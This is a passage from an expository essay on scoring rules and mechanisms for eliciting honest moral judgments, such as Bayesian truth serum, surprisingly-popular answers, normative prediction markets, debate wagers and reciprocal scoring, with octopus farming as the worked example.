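Adding the prediction scores, with α = 1, gives the judges' total scores. In state A, a judge who says "wrong" gets +0.13 and a dissenter gets −1.21. In state B, the judge who says "wrong" gets −0.42 and the dissenter gets +0.42. Weighted by the number of judges on each side, the totals add up to zero in both states, so the organiser only moves money between judges. A judge who finds the farming wrong and says so expects to lose 0.06 overall. She would lose more by lying, but she might prefer not to take part, so the organiser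 may also have to pay judges a flat fee.

### What the theorem assumes

Prelec proved that if the pool is large enough, honest verdicts and predictions form a strict equilibrium, meaning that a judge who departs from honesty while the others are honest expects a lower score. Carvalho and Larson list what the theorem requires. Judges must care about their expected score, share a common prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Two judges must draw the same conclusions about everyone else if and only if they hold the same view. Finally, the pool must be large enough that a single answer barely changes the totals, which they consider by far the most stringent requirement.

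The common prior assumption may be harder to satisfy on moral questions. The fishmonger, who finds octopus farming wrong but expects only 60% of the pool to agree, is better off lying under the serum too. If the other judges are as described, answering "wrong" has the higher expected information score only for someone who expects more than about 65% of the pool to give that answer. The fishmonger's expected score is −0.15 for answering "wrong" and +0.09 for answering "not wrong".

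Asking for predictions does help if all the judges share his outlook. Suppose they all start by giving state A a probability of about 16% instead of 50%, so that everyone who finds the farming wrong expects 60% agreement. If the organiser used the 2005 method and still assumed 50%, all of those who find it wrong would have a reason to lie. Under the serum, their predictions change along with their beliefs, and each of them expects +0.03 for honesty and −0.26 for lying. The serum therefore still rewards honesty when the organiser is wrong about the judges' shared prior, but not when a judge's prior differs from everyone else's.

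The requirement about people who hold the same view can also fail when they hold it for different reasons. One judge may object to octopus farming because the animals suffer, and another because her religion forbids eating octopus. The second may reasonably expect far fewer people to agree with her, which would put her in the fishmonger's position. The organiser could offer "wrong because of the suffering" and "wrong for another reason" as separate answers. But each judge would then have to predict more percentages, and Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, point out that prediction gets harder as the number of answers grows.

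Like the 2005 method, the serum can't reward honesty once everyone knows from a reliable poll how opinion is split, because both answers then score zero.

The serum does better than the 2005 method when judges might all give the same answer. If everyone says "wrong" and predicts that everyone will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and each judge scores zero. Honest judges have an average information score of +0.084. With α = 1 the prediction penalties cancel this out, but if the organiser sets α at one half, honest judges keep 0.042 points on average, while judges who all say "wrong" still score zero. Kong and Schoenebeck report that Prelec also proved that the honest equilibrium gives the group at least as high a total score as any other. That result covers only strategies based on the judges' considered verdicts, so it doesn't rule out a higher-scoring equilibrium in which they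 all follow a shared cue that takes little effort to observe.

### Small groups and extreme predictions

Witkowski and Parkes show that the theorem can fail badly for small groups. In their example, three people each have a "high" or "low" signal about a question. A person with a high signal expects a total score of −0.45 for reporting "high" and +0.30 for reporting "low", even if the other two are honest.

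The octopus judges have the same problem. Prelec's version for finite groups leaves out the respondent and one other person when it counts the answers, then adds one imaginary vote for each answer to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In a group of three, that leaves one real vote and two imaginary ones. If the real vote is for "wrong", the count is 67% for "wrong", but the judge who cast that vote predicted 76%. "Wrong" therefore looks less common than predicted even when the only real vote is for it. Averaged over the pairings, a judge who finds the farming wrong has an expected information score of −0.23 for honesty and +0.34 for lying, so this judge does better to say "not wrong", which is also the dissenter's best answer. With these beliefs, honest verdicts become the best reply once the group has eight members. That minimum depends on the prior, so an organiser who doesn't know the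 prior can't tell whether the group is big enough.

Extreme predictions can also make scores infinite. If a judge predicts that 100% of the pool will say "wrong" and one person does not, her prediction score is minus infinity. Her prediction of 0% for "not wrong" also makes the geometric mean for that answer zero, so the dissenters' information scores become infinite. Carvalho and Larson avoid this by mixing every prediction and every observed share with an even split, which gets a small weight. With two answers and a weight of 1%, a prediction of 0% counts as 0.5%, and each score lies between about −10.6 and +5.3 when α = 1. The adjustment slightly distorts the incentives, but the organiser can make the distortion as small as he likes by reducing the weight.

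Witkowski and Parkes deal with both problems in their robust Bayesian truth serum, first published in 2012. It works for any group of three or more judges, provided the question has only two answers. The judges make the same two reports as before. To score a judge's verdict, the organiser takes a second judge's prediction and moves it by its distance from the nearer end of the scale, up if the first judge said "wrong" and down if she said "not wrong". The organiser then scores the adjusted prediction against a third judge's verdict.

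Suppose the organiser is scoring the dissenter, and the second judge finds the farming wrong and predicts 76%. The nearer end of the scale is 24 points away, so the adjusted prediction is 100% if the dissenter says "wrong" and 51% if she says "not wrong". If she knew the second judge's verdict as well as her own, she would put the probability that the third judge says "wrong" at 61%, which is closer to 51% than to 100%. If the second judge is also a dissenter and predicts 57%, the adjusted prediction is either 100% or 13%, and she would put the probability at 52%, which is closer to 13%, so "not wrong" is the better answer in both cases.

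This works because the second judge's prediction always lies between what the first judge would believe if her own verdict were "wrong" and what she would believe if it were "not wrong". Moving the prediction towards her real verdict therefore brings it closer to her real belief than moving it the other way. The organiser has to use a quadratic rule like Brier's, under which the expected loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the belief, so that the closer prediction always scores better. The logarithmic rule doesn't guarantee this. Scores for the adjusted prediction run from 0 to 1. The dissenter expects 0.69 for honesty and 0.57 for lying, while the other judges expect 0.76 and 0.70. The organiser adds a quadratic score for the judge's own prediction, so each judge's total lies between 0 and 2.

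The repair again gives judges a reason to coordinate on a unanimous answer. If they all say "wrong" and predict 100%, each gets the maximum score of 2, while honest judges in the octopus example average 1.53. Witkowski and Parkes suggest fixing the total budget, leaving one randomly chosen person out of the scoring, and paying that person whatever is left over. The group then can't increase its total payment by coordinating, but the method requires at least four people, none of whom may know who has been left out.

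Witkowski and Parkes also describe a method of theirs that doesn't need a common prior, but the organiser has to question people both before and after they receive their signal. They note that this rules out ordinary opinion polls, where people arrive with their opinions already formed. It would also rule out familiar moral disputes such as abortion. The method might work for an unfamiliar case if judges predicted the pool's verdict before reading the details.

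*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the robust version to questions with more than two answers, while keeping the guarantee for small groups. It also showed that any such mechanism needs some restriction on the prior if the organiser doesn't know it. Their *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (2014) dropped the earlier paper's extra assumptions about how people update their beliefs. Its mechanism can handle continuous signals if the priors are smooth enough, which could matter for a debater whose confidence might be anything from 0% to 100%.

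Peer Truth Serum doesn't require respondents to predict other people's answers, and it still works in small groups. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which uses mechanisms of this kind to train a language model, notes that Peer Truth Serum and Prelec's serum both give a higher reward for rarer answers, while the robust version of Prelec's serum does not.

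The other method is choice-matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*. In its main form, respondents again give an answer and a prediction, but each person's score is her own prediction score plus the average prediction score of everyone who gave the same answer. Her answer therefore determines whose predictions count toward her score. Under the logarithmic rule, the dissenter expects the other dissenters to average −0.05 and the judges who find the farming wrong to average −0.14, so she does best to give the dissenting answer. Judges who find it wrong expect −0.10 from their own side and −0.18 from the other. This score is easier to explain to respondents than a ratio of logarithms. The method works if people who truly hold the same answer have similar enough beliefs, so the fishmonger could still be a problem. Cvitanić and colleagues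 also allow some other forecast, or a personal choice between products, in place of the prediction of other people's answers.

### From scoring people to choosing an answer

The serum scores people but doesn't determine which answer to accept. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two reports to choose one. Its rule is to pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share of the votes is higher than the average share that respondents predicted for it.

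They illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% say yes as things are, and that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. If respondents know these two figures but not which applies, their predictions of the "yes" share will fall between 60% and 90%. The actual 60% is then lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, adds that the rule would also have been right if Philadelphia had been the capital, because 90% would then have said yes, more than predicted.

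Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule picks the correct answer to a yes-or-no question under certain conditions. There must be very many respondents, and their evidence must be independent once the truth is fixed. They must all know how likely each kind of evidence is if the answer is yes and if it is no, and must reason from it by Bayes' rule. Each votes for the answer they find more probable, and at least some must vote for the wrong one. The correct answer then gets a larger share of the votes than it would if it were false. Everyone predicts a weighted average of those two shares, so nobody predicts a larger share for the correct answer than it gets, and anyone who is less than certain predicts a smaller one.

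In state A of the octopus example, 90% of the judges say "wrong" and the average prediction is 74%, so "wrong" is surprisingly popular. In state B, 50% say "wrong" and the average prediction is 66%, so "not wrong" is surprisingly popular, although a vote would end in a tie. The rule identifies the state of the pool correctly both times. But the theorem would apply to octopus farming itself only if people judged as in state A when the farming is wrong and as in state B when it is not, and the judges' reports cannot establish that they do.

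Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can be relied on to find the correct answer, even if everyone is honest and rational. That includes asking people how confident they are and giving more weight to the confident ones, which might seem simpler. Prelec and colleagues compare the Philadelphia question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their model, 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and only 17% would say yes if Columbia were not.

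| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions. A judge who had only honest statements of confidence from many debaters would face the same difficulty, because the debaters could be equally confident whichever side was right.

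With more than two answers, several can be more popular than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues use a different calculation. For each answer k, they multiply its share of the votes by

Σᵢ P(i | k) / P(k | i),

where P(i | k) is the share that people who chose k predict for answer i. They then pick the answer with the largest result. This works if there are as many kinds of evidence as there are answers, and if the people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. In the octopus example the multiplier is 1.43 for "wrong" and 3.33 for "not wrong". These are 1/0.7 and 1/0.3, the same amounts that Peer Truth Serum pays for a match. The calculation recovers from the judges' predictions the background frequencies that Peer Truth Serum needs the organiser to know beforehand.

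The simple rule also tolerates some errors in reasoning. The result is the same if people predict only the votes in the world they consider more likely, instead of averaging over both. If some find the prediction too hard and say 50%, the outcome moves towards the majority's answer. McCoy and Prelec have built a statistical model that allows for such errors and gives a probability for each answer, so an organiser can tell a clear result from a narrow one.

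Deliberate manipulation is more serious. Respondents who care about the outcome can make their favoured answer look surprisingly popular by predicting few votes for it. Suppose state B holds. If every judge who finds octopus farming wrong predicted that 43% of the pool would agree, instead of the 76% she expects, "wrong" would become the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues recommend paying respondents with the Bayesian truth serum to discourage this. With α = 1, each of these judges would expect to lose about 0.22 points by making the false prediction, so the organiser would have to make points valuable enough for that loss to outweigh her desire for "wrong" to win.

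## Can a moral claim be scored by what a later judge decides?

An organiser who has no outcome to score against can create one by naming a judge. The question "Is octopus farming wrong?" never resolves, but the organiser can instead ask "Will this judge, after two days of hearings next March, find that octopus farming is wrong?" and score the forecasts with the Brier rule once the judge decides. The judge's answer is a later verdict, meaning a judgment made after the forecasters report by someone with more time, information or argument. Scoring against a later verdict doesn't require a large pool of forecasters or a common prior among them, and each forecaster does best to report what she expects, whatever the others do. However, her forecast is about the judge's decision, and it may be weak evidence of whether octopus farming is wrong.

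### Markets in a stranger's verdict

Michael Abramowicz, a law professor, built a system of decision-making on this idea in his 2008 book *Predictocracy*. He summarised it that year in posts on a legal blog (Volokh 2008, *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging*). In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. In what Abramowicz calls a normative market, the event is somebody's value judgment. A council could use such a market to decide whether to license an octopus farm.

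1. The council subsidises a market in what an evaluator would decide about the licence.
2. It does whatever the market predicts.
3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.10, all the traders get their money back and the case is over.
4. Otherwise the council picks one evaluator at random from a pool. She hears detailed arguments and eventually explains what she would have decided.
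5. Her verdict settles the bets but does not affect the licence.

Abramowicz argues that groups normally have to choose between asking everyone, though most people know little about the question, and asking a few people who may be unrepresentative. In his scheme, the evaluator can study the case at length because only one case in ten needs her. The traders don't know who she will be, so they have to average over the whole pool of possible evaluators, which he calls "virtual representativeness". If two-thirds of the pool would refuse the licence, a judge drawn at random would grant it one time in three, but a market whose traders knew the split would refuse it every time. A foolish evaluator costs some traders money but can't cause a bad decision.

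Bribing the evaluator is also difficult, because her verdict comes after the decision. The farm's owner would have to convince traders in advance that he would bribe whoever was chosen as evaluator. A critical *Book review* of *Predictocracy* agrees that this would weaken interest groups in some cases, but expects that the evaluator will often belong to the interest group herself. It also doubts that the subsidies would be affordable for small disputes. Abramowicz does not want to rewrite the constitution, and suggests that the forecast could serve as a recommendation.

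### Paying for one verdict in ten

If only a tenth of the cases are judged, paying ten times as much for each one keeps honesty just as rewarding on average but makes the payments riskier, as with weather forecasts that are only sometimes checked. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the evaluator will say "wrong", and the organiser pays her £100 minus £100 times her Brier penalty. If she reports 70%, she gets £91 if the evaluator says "wrong" and £51 otherwise. If she reports 90%, she gets £99 or £19.

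| Payment | Average pay for reporting 70% | Average pay for reporting 90% | Standard deviation if she reports 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim judged | £79 | £75 | £18 |
| One claim in ten judged, ten times the pay | £79 | £75 | £244 |
| One in ten judged, £75 flat plus ten times the difference from £75 | £79 | £75 | £59 |

Honesty is worth £4 more to the forecaster in every row, but in the second row she has a 90% chance of earning nothing and a 10% chance of earning up to £910. Over a hundred independent claims, her total would average £7,900 under either of the first two schemes. The standard deviation would be £183 if an evaluator judged every claim and £2,440 if each claim had a 10% chance of being judged. The flat fee in the third row removes most of this extra risk, but the forecaster has to accept a 3% chance of owing the organiser £165.

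The economist Robin Hanson had already found a way to finance the judging. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) proposed that scientists bet on disputed claims, which expert panels or randomly selected juries would settle much later. His example is Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which geologists dismissed in 1915 and accepted half a century later. Wegener could have opened a market for a panel of geologists to judge in a hundred years, and offered a small bet at odds implying at least a 20% chance that he was right. His opponents would have had to bet against him or leave those odds unchallenged. Once the evidence improved, he or his children could have sold his bets without waiting for the panel.

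Many bets would be too small to pay for a judge. Suppose two people have $10 at stake, and the judge costs $5 but may take at most a tenth of the stakes. Hanson's solution is an "audit lottery", in which the bank gambles the $10 for roughly a one-in-five chance of $50. If the bank wins, it can pay the judge and reward whoever was right. If it loses, the bets become worthless and no judge is needed. Hanson thinks risk aversion limits this method, since most people value a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion dollars less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand dollars. The same limit applies to any organiser who evaluates very few claims and raises the payments to match.

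### Wagers that pay for the judge's time

Paul Christiano, one of the proposers of AI debate, has suggested using bets to work out which arguments a busy judge needs to hear. Alice thinks octopus farming is wrong and Bob thinks it isn't. Both want to convince Judy, who has less time and background knowledge than they do. They bet on what Judy would conclude if she heard them out.

Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that Judy would say "wrong", and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. Alice will pay up to £80 for a ticket that pays £100 if Judy says "wrong", and Bob will pay up to £60 for one that pays £100 if she doesn't. Judy can sell both tickets for £140 and will owe £100 whatever she decides, so she earns £40 for hearing the case and has no financial reason to favour either side. If her time is worth £100, the winning ticket has to pay £250.

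Judy therefore raises the stakes until either the gap between Alice's and Bob's odds pays for her time, and she hears the arguments, or their odds come together, and she uses the shared figure without hearing them. Small stakes would not be enough, because Alice might risk 10p to win 1p just to impress Judy. Large stakes also give Alice and Bob a reason to settle the matter between themselves, by consulting an expert or asking Judy one key question, since any gap between their odds is money they lose to her.

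The same procedure works for parts of an argument. If Alice summarises a study of pain in octopuses and Bob thinks the summary is misleading, he can offer his own, and they can bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. Judy can then rule on a dispute too large for her to examine in full. Christiano imagined the arguers as very intelligent machines, and suggested that they bet points representing minutes of Judy's attention instead of money.

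Unlike Abramowicz's evaluator, Judy hears only the cases that Alice and Bob disagree about. If they both mispredict her judgment in the same way, or privately agree to say 95%, their odds match and she never hears the case. Having her occasionally hear a randomly chosen case would expose the shared mistake or the collusion.

### Can anyone predict a considered verdict?

These proposals depend on forecasters being able to predict what someone will think after long consideration. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested whether algorithms could do this, using about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Participants gave a probability that a statement was true after a few seconds' thought, then had two chances to revise it. They had just over four minutes in all for estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale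 weighs less than 50,000 kg, and eight minutes for claims by American politicians, for which they could also search the web. The algorithms learned from a mixture of quick and slow judgments, then predicted slow judgments that were not in the training data.

The best algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.098 on the estimation questions, compared with 0.138 for always guessing 50%. On the political claims it did only slightly better than always guessing 50%, at 0.123 against 0.137. Evans and colleagues also tried a "clairvoyant" method, which had the true answers and predicted that everyone would give them with complete certainty. Its errors were 0.216 and 0.242, far worse than always guessing 50%. People were often unsure or mistaken, so even a forecaster who knows the truth needs to know how the judge will respond to it.

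Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test because the slow judgments were too similar to the quick ones and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. They also asked researchers how useful they found particular papers, a question with no objective answer, but got too few responses. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, the organisation that ran the project with Oxford researchers, connects the work to a larger plan for training fast AI systems to predict increasingly careful human judgments.

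A later trial came closer to Abramowicz's design. In *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, forecasters predicted what one researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. She then investigated eight of them, chosen at random. Nineteen people recruited through forecasting networks had an average logarithmic score of −0.5, about what a forecaster gets for giving 70% probability to something that happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it 5%. Online crowdworkers scored about as badly, but they spent less time on the task and didn't know who the judge was.

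The good forecasts cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, and the companion post, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, calculates that money spent on the forecasters bought 72% as much as money spent on her. She had read their comments, with the predictions removed, so their arguments may have influenced her verdicts. Predicting one researcher with a public record on historical claims is probably easier than predicting a stranger's view of octopus farming.

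Language models could make the forecasting much cheaper. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussion improved the judgments of groups of small, inexpensive models from different families. The tasks included matching a human verdict in expert evaluation.

### Eighty per cent sure, forty per cent reported

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that octopus farming is wrong but expects only 40% of the evaluators to say it is wrong. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.24 if she reports 40% and 0.40 if she reports her own 80%, so she should report 40%. Someone who is only 10% sure that the farming is wrong but expects the same split among the evaluators should also report 40%, so the organiser can't tell from the reports that the two forecasters disagree.

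Both answered the organiser's question honestly with 40%, but anyone who read that number as their moral confidence would be badly wrong about each of them.

The two numbers do coincide under certain conditions. Call a person's degree of belief her credence. Let W be the claim that the farming is wrong, let I be everything the forecaster knows now, and let J be everything the judge will know when she rules. If J includes all of I, and both people reason correctly from the same prior, then

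E[P(W | J) | I] = P(W | I).

The left side is the credence the forecaster expects the judge to have, and the right side is the forecaster's own. To see why they are equal, suppose the forecaster's information leaves 100 equally likely possibilities, and the farming is wrong in 80 of them, so the forecaster's credence is 80%. The judge will learn one more thing, which narrows the possibilities to a particular group of 60 or to the other 40. If the farming is wrong in 54 of the 60, it must be wrong in 26 of the 40. The judge's credence will then be either 90% or 65%, and the forecaster's expectation of it is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.80. The result is the same however the new information divides the 100 possibilities, because the groups together always contain the same 80 in which the farming is wrong.

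Philosophers know this idea best as a rule about one's own future opinions, which Bas van Fraassen named the Reflection principle. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, gives a general form, in which a person who is certain she will stay rational should now have the credence she expects to have later. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, extends it to other people. If you defer completely to an adviser's judgment, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence.

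The result holds for the judge's credence but can fail for a yes-or-no verdict. In the example, the judge's credence ends up above 50% whatever she learns, so she is certain to say "wrong" if she has to answer yes or no. A forecaster who is only 80% sure should then report 100%. The organiser can avoid this by asking the judge for a probability c and setting the penalty for a report r at (r − c)², which is lowest on average when r is the expected value of c. Hanson's 1990 judges could likewise declare a claim 98% valid and divide the stakes accordingly.

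The organiser may not need the judge to do much new research. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* points out that once an evaluator knows everything the forecasters know, further research makes her verdict more variable without changing what well-calibrated forecasters expect it to be. In the example, a judge who learned nothing new would say 80% and one who investigated would say 90% or 65%, but the forecaster's best report is 80% either way. The organiser could therefore have the judge spend her time mastering the forecasters' evidence, but would still have to check that the forecasters were well calibrated.

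A judge who knows less than the forecaster can sometimes still score her, provided she speaks openly. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have the same credence once their credences are common knowledge. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a version that applies during a conversation, while both people are still learning. If A and B have the same prior, A can't tell B in which direction B's later opinion will differ from A's current one. *We Can't Foresee to Disagree* gives the example of someone who tells you that it will probably rain tomorrow, but that in an hour you will think it probably won't. Rational people with the same prior could never say this to each other, because the listener would take the remark into account. So if a forecaster tells the judge "I'm 80% sure, but I expect you to end up at 40%", either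 they have different priors or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

### Testing the conditions on octopus farming

The judge can read everything the forecaster has read about octopus nervous systems, but other grounds for a moral opinion are harder to pass on. Someone who has looked after octopuses for ten years may be confident for reasons she can't put into a brief, and she should expect a judge who has only the brief to be less sure. The problem is more serious in AI debate, where the debaters know more than the judge. A later judge may also have lost information that people have now. Elga amends the Reflection principle to allow for such loss when the adviser is one's own future self.

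More information doesn't help if the judge handles it badly. Van Fraassen (1995) says that critics of Reflection mostly used cases like that of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would impair his judgment. Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) gives the example of a person who is sure that after ten drinks she would be sure she could drive safely. Reflection would require her to be sure now that she could drive safely after ten drinks, which is absurd. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* describes the principle as requiring people to treat their future selves as experts, but the drinker knows that she would not be an expert on her driving after ten drinks.

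A forecaster might think of later judges of octopus farming in the same way. If she expects the industry to grow, she may predict that by 2050 most judges will eat farmed octopus and have found reasons to approve of it. She would report a low number while remaining just as sure that the farming is wrong. The judges of 2050 might reply that she was squeamish about an unfamiliar food. Everyone agrees that alcohol impairs judgment, and they can measure how much the drinker has had. No such test exists for moral judgment, so the forecaster and the judges can each explain away the other's view.

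The common prior is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the forecaster and the judge have the same evidence and agree that it multiplies the odds that octopus farming is wrong by four. If the forecaster started at 50% and the judge at about 14% (one in seven), the forecaster is now at 80% and the judge at 40%. This gap comes entirely from their starting points, and hearing the same evidence again would not close it. They might also disagree about which evidence to trust, such as whether strong revulsion counts for anything, and then further argument might not bring them closer.

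*Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues that reasonable people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. To keep a prior that differs from the judge's, the forecaster has to believe that the process that gave her that prior was connected to the truth in a way that the judge's was not. An animal-rights campaigner may believe this about a childhood spent with animals, and a fishmonger may believe it about a childhood on the docks. If both admitted that their upbringing had given them their priors more or less at random, Hanson's argument would give them reason to bring those priors closer together. But many people don't think of their deepest moral convictions as accidents, and a scoring rule can't persuade them to.

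### Who picks the judge?

An organiser can change a forecaster's best report by choosing different judges, even if the facts about octopuses stay the same. If 70% of a panel of moral philosophers would call octopus farming wrong, and 30% of a panel of mayors from fishing towns would, the forecaster should report 70% when the philosophers are judging and 30% when the mayors are.

Hanson's 1990 proposal lets bettors choose among judging panels, and treats a lasting difference in the odds on the same claim as a sign that one of the panels is biased. This is reasonable for a question about the angle of a chemical bond, because two competent panels should eventually give the same answer. Hanson expected opinions on most scientific questions to converge with enough study and evidence, but thought that the morality of abortion "may not fare as well". A panel can still settle a bet on abortion, since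 it only has to vote. But without convergence the result depends on who is on the panel, and if the odds are 70% under one panel and 30% under another, the difference doesn't show which panel is biased.

Abramowicz warns that "an informed dolt is still a dolt", and would rather draw evaluators from a body like the judiciary, chosen by indirectly elected representatives. That might make their verdicts a fair basis for licensing decisions, but it doesn't mean they know more about right and wrong than other people. Dowding argues that society should accept advice from official bodies on moral issues, but not because their members know better what is moral. If he is right, a good forecast of such a body's verdict could sensibly guide the council and still be weak evidence about whether octopus farming is wrong.

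A later judge may know more, for example about what octopuses feel, and she no longer has a decision to protect. Abramowicz adds that a delay of about ten years would keep the politics of the moment from deciding who judges. People who trust later verdicts can also point to slavery, which earlier generations defended and later ones condemned. But each generation judges the past by its own standards, so the most recent opinions would look like an improvement even if moral opinion had only drifted. A forecaster paid according to a 2075 verdict on eating meat might do well by extending the trend in polls, without thinking about the ethics.

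Hanson has since proposed longer delays for judging scientific work. *Reforming Academic Incentives* proposes that traders bet on what experts chosen a hundred years from now will say about today's research. *How To Fund Prestige Science* proposes that historians evaluate a random selection of papers after about 30 years, and that later historians evaluate those historians. A similar chain of moral judges would give every panel except the last a reason to think about its successors' opinion.

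## What if no judge ever rules?

Scoring people against a later verdict requires a judge everyone accepts, and the campaigner and the fishmonger may never agree on one for octopus farming. The organiser can still ask each person for a probability instead of a verdict and score it against what other forecasters say. Reciprocal scoring compares each person's probability with the forecasts of a separate group, while a self-resolving prediction market compares it with the last person's answer.

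### Predicting a skilled group

For reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues recruit forecasters with good records and split them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other team to research the question well, she can best predict its answer by researching the question herself.

But she might also expect the other team not to do the work. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these numbers is an equilibrium, because anyone who alone gives a different number loses the prize.

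Now suppose Anna always does the careful work. Bob and Charlie can't win by saying zero or 100 million, so only the 500 million equilibrium is left. They don't have to know which forecaster is conscientious, as long as they know one is. They also have to expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, and the prize has to be worth the effort.

This argument depends heavily on the all-or-nothing prize. The practical version of reciprocal scoring rewards closeness to a median, which one conscientious forecaster hardly affects. If eleven members of a team of twelve say zero, the median is zero whatever Anna says. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post on forecasting, adds that good forecasters who expect a weak answer from weak colleagues will predict the weak answer too. So most of the forecasters have to be skilled and know this about one another.

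A forecaster may also leave out what only she knows. If she has read an article in an uncommon language, she scores better by ignoring it unless she thinks the other team has found it too. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Sharing within large teams would not help someone whose confidence comes from ten years of caring for octopuses, since nobody on the other team can look up that experience.

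Even diligent forecasters have a reason to shade their reports towards what everyone believed at the start. Suppose the octopus judges must estimate the probability that the pool is in state A, where 90% of judges find the farming wrong. A judge who finds it wrong puts the probability at 64%, and a dissenter puts it at 17%. If the others report honestly, the first judge expects their average report to be 53% and the dissenter expects 44%, so each should report that expected average instead. Once they expect everyone to make this adjustment, they should adjust again, and the gap keeps shrinking until both give the same number. Karger and colleagues avoid the problem in their formal model by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting estimate, so each one's own research is her best guide to what the others have found.

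### Ten questions that resolved

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers they would soon know, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes on a given day. Their analysis covers 1,284 people recruited online, who each answered ten questions. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. One group competed on accuracy, measured by a version of the Brier score. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier forecasting tournament. The researchers chose the third group's winners at random.

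The errors in the table are on a standardised scale, where a more negative number means greater accuracy.

| Basis for the prize | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full range of estimates | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against the outcomes, and clearly better than the lottery. On the secondary measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, scoring against the outcomes did better by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). The superforecasters beat all three groups on the main measure, with a median of −0.87.

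Lehmann objects that this was not quite a test of two groups predicting each other. The participants may have assumed that the superforecasters' answers would be close to the truth, and much closer than their own. This would have given them a stronger reason to report their honest best estimates than if they had been predicting people like themselves. The superforecasters were also competing for a prize based on the actual outcomes, so the participants' incentives still depended indirectly on the truth.

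### Thirteen pandemic policies

The second study had no such anchor. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 as things stood, under eleven possible policies, and under two combinations of policies. The teams worked separately for two weeks, and each forecaster's bonus depended on how far her forecasts were from the other team's median.

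The teams ranked the policies similarly. The rank correlation between their estimates of lives saved was 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Collectively, they expected a mask mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, preventing more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something different, by about 15% on average.

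The forecasters agreed on how to rank the policies, but nobody can check their policy estimates directly. Their forecasts of total deaths did resolve, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low position of a ban on large gatherings, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the best single policy. According to Astral Codex Ten, a perfect match with the best published study would not have been very impressive, because the forecasters could have found the study and copied its results. The two teams could also have agreed partly because they had read the same sources.

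### A reference group for ethics

In both studies, the forecasters had good reason to respect the people they were predicting, who had been right about many earlier questions that resolved. Nobody has a record like that on moral questions. Moral philosophers have training and know the arguments, but no one has been able to count how often they are right. Superforecasters might judge well how a farmed octopus responds to injury but be no better than other people at judging whether the injury makes farming octopuses wrong. An organiser could look for people who have correctly predicted the verdicts of later judges, but that record would show only that they are good at predicting judges.

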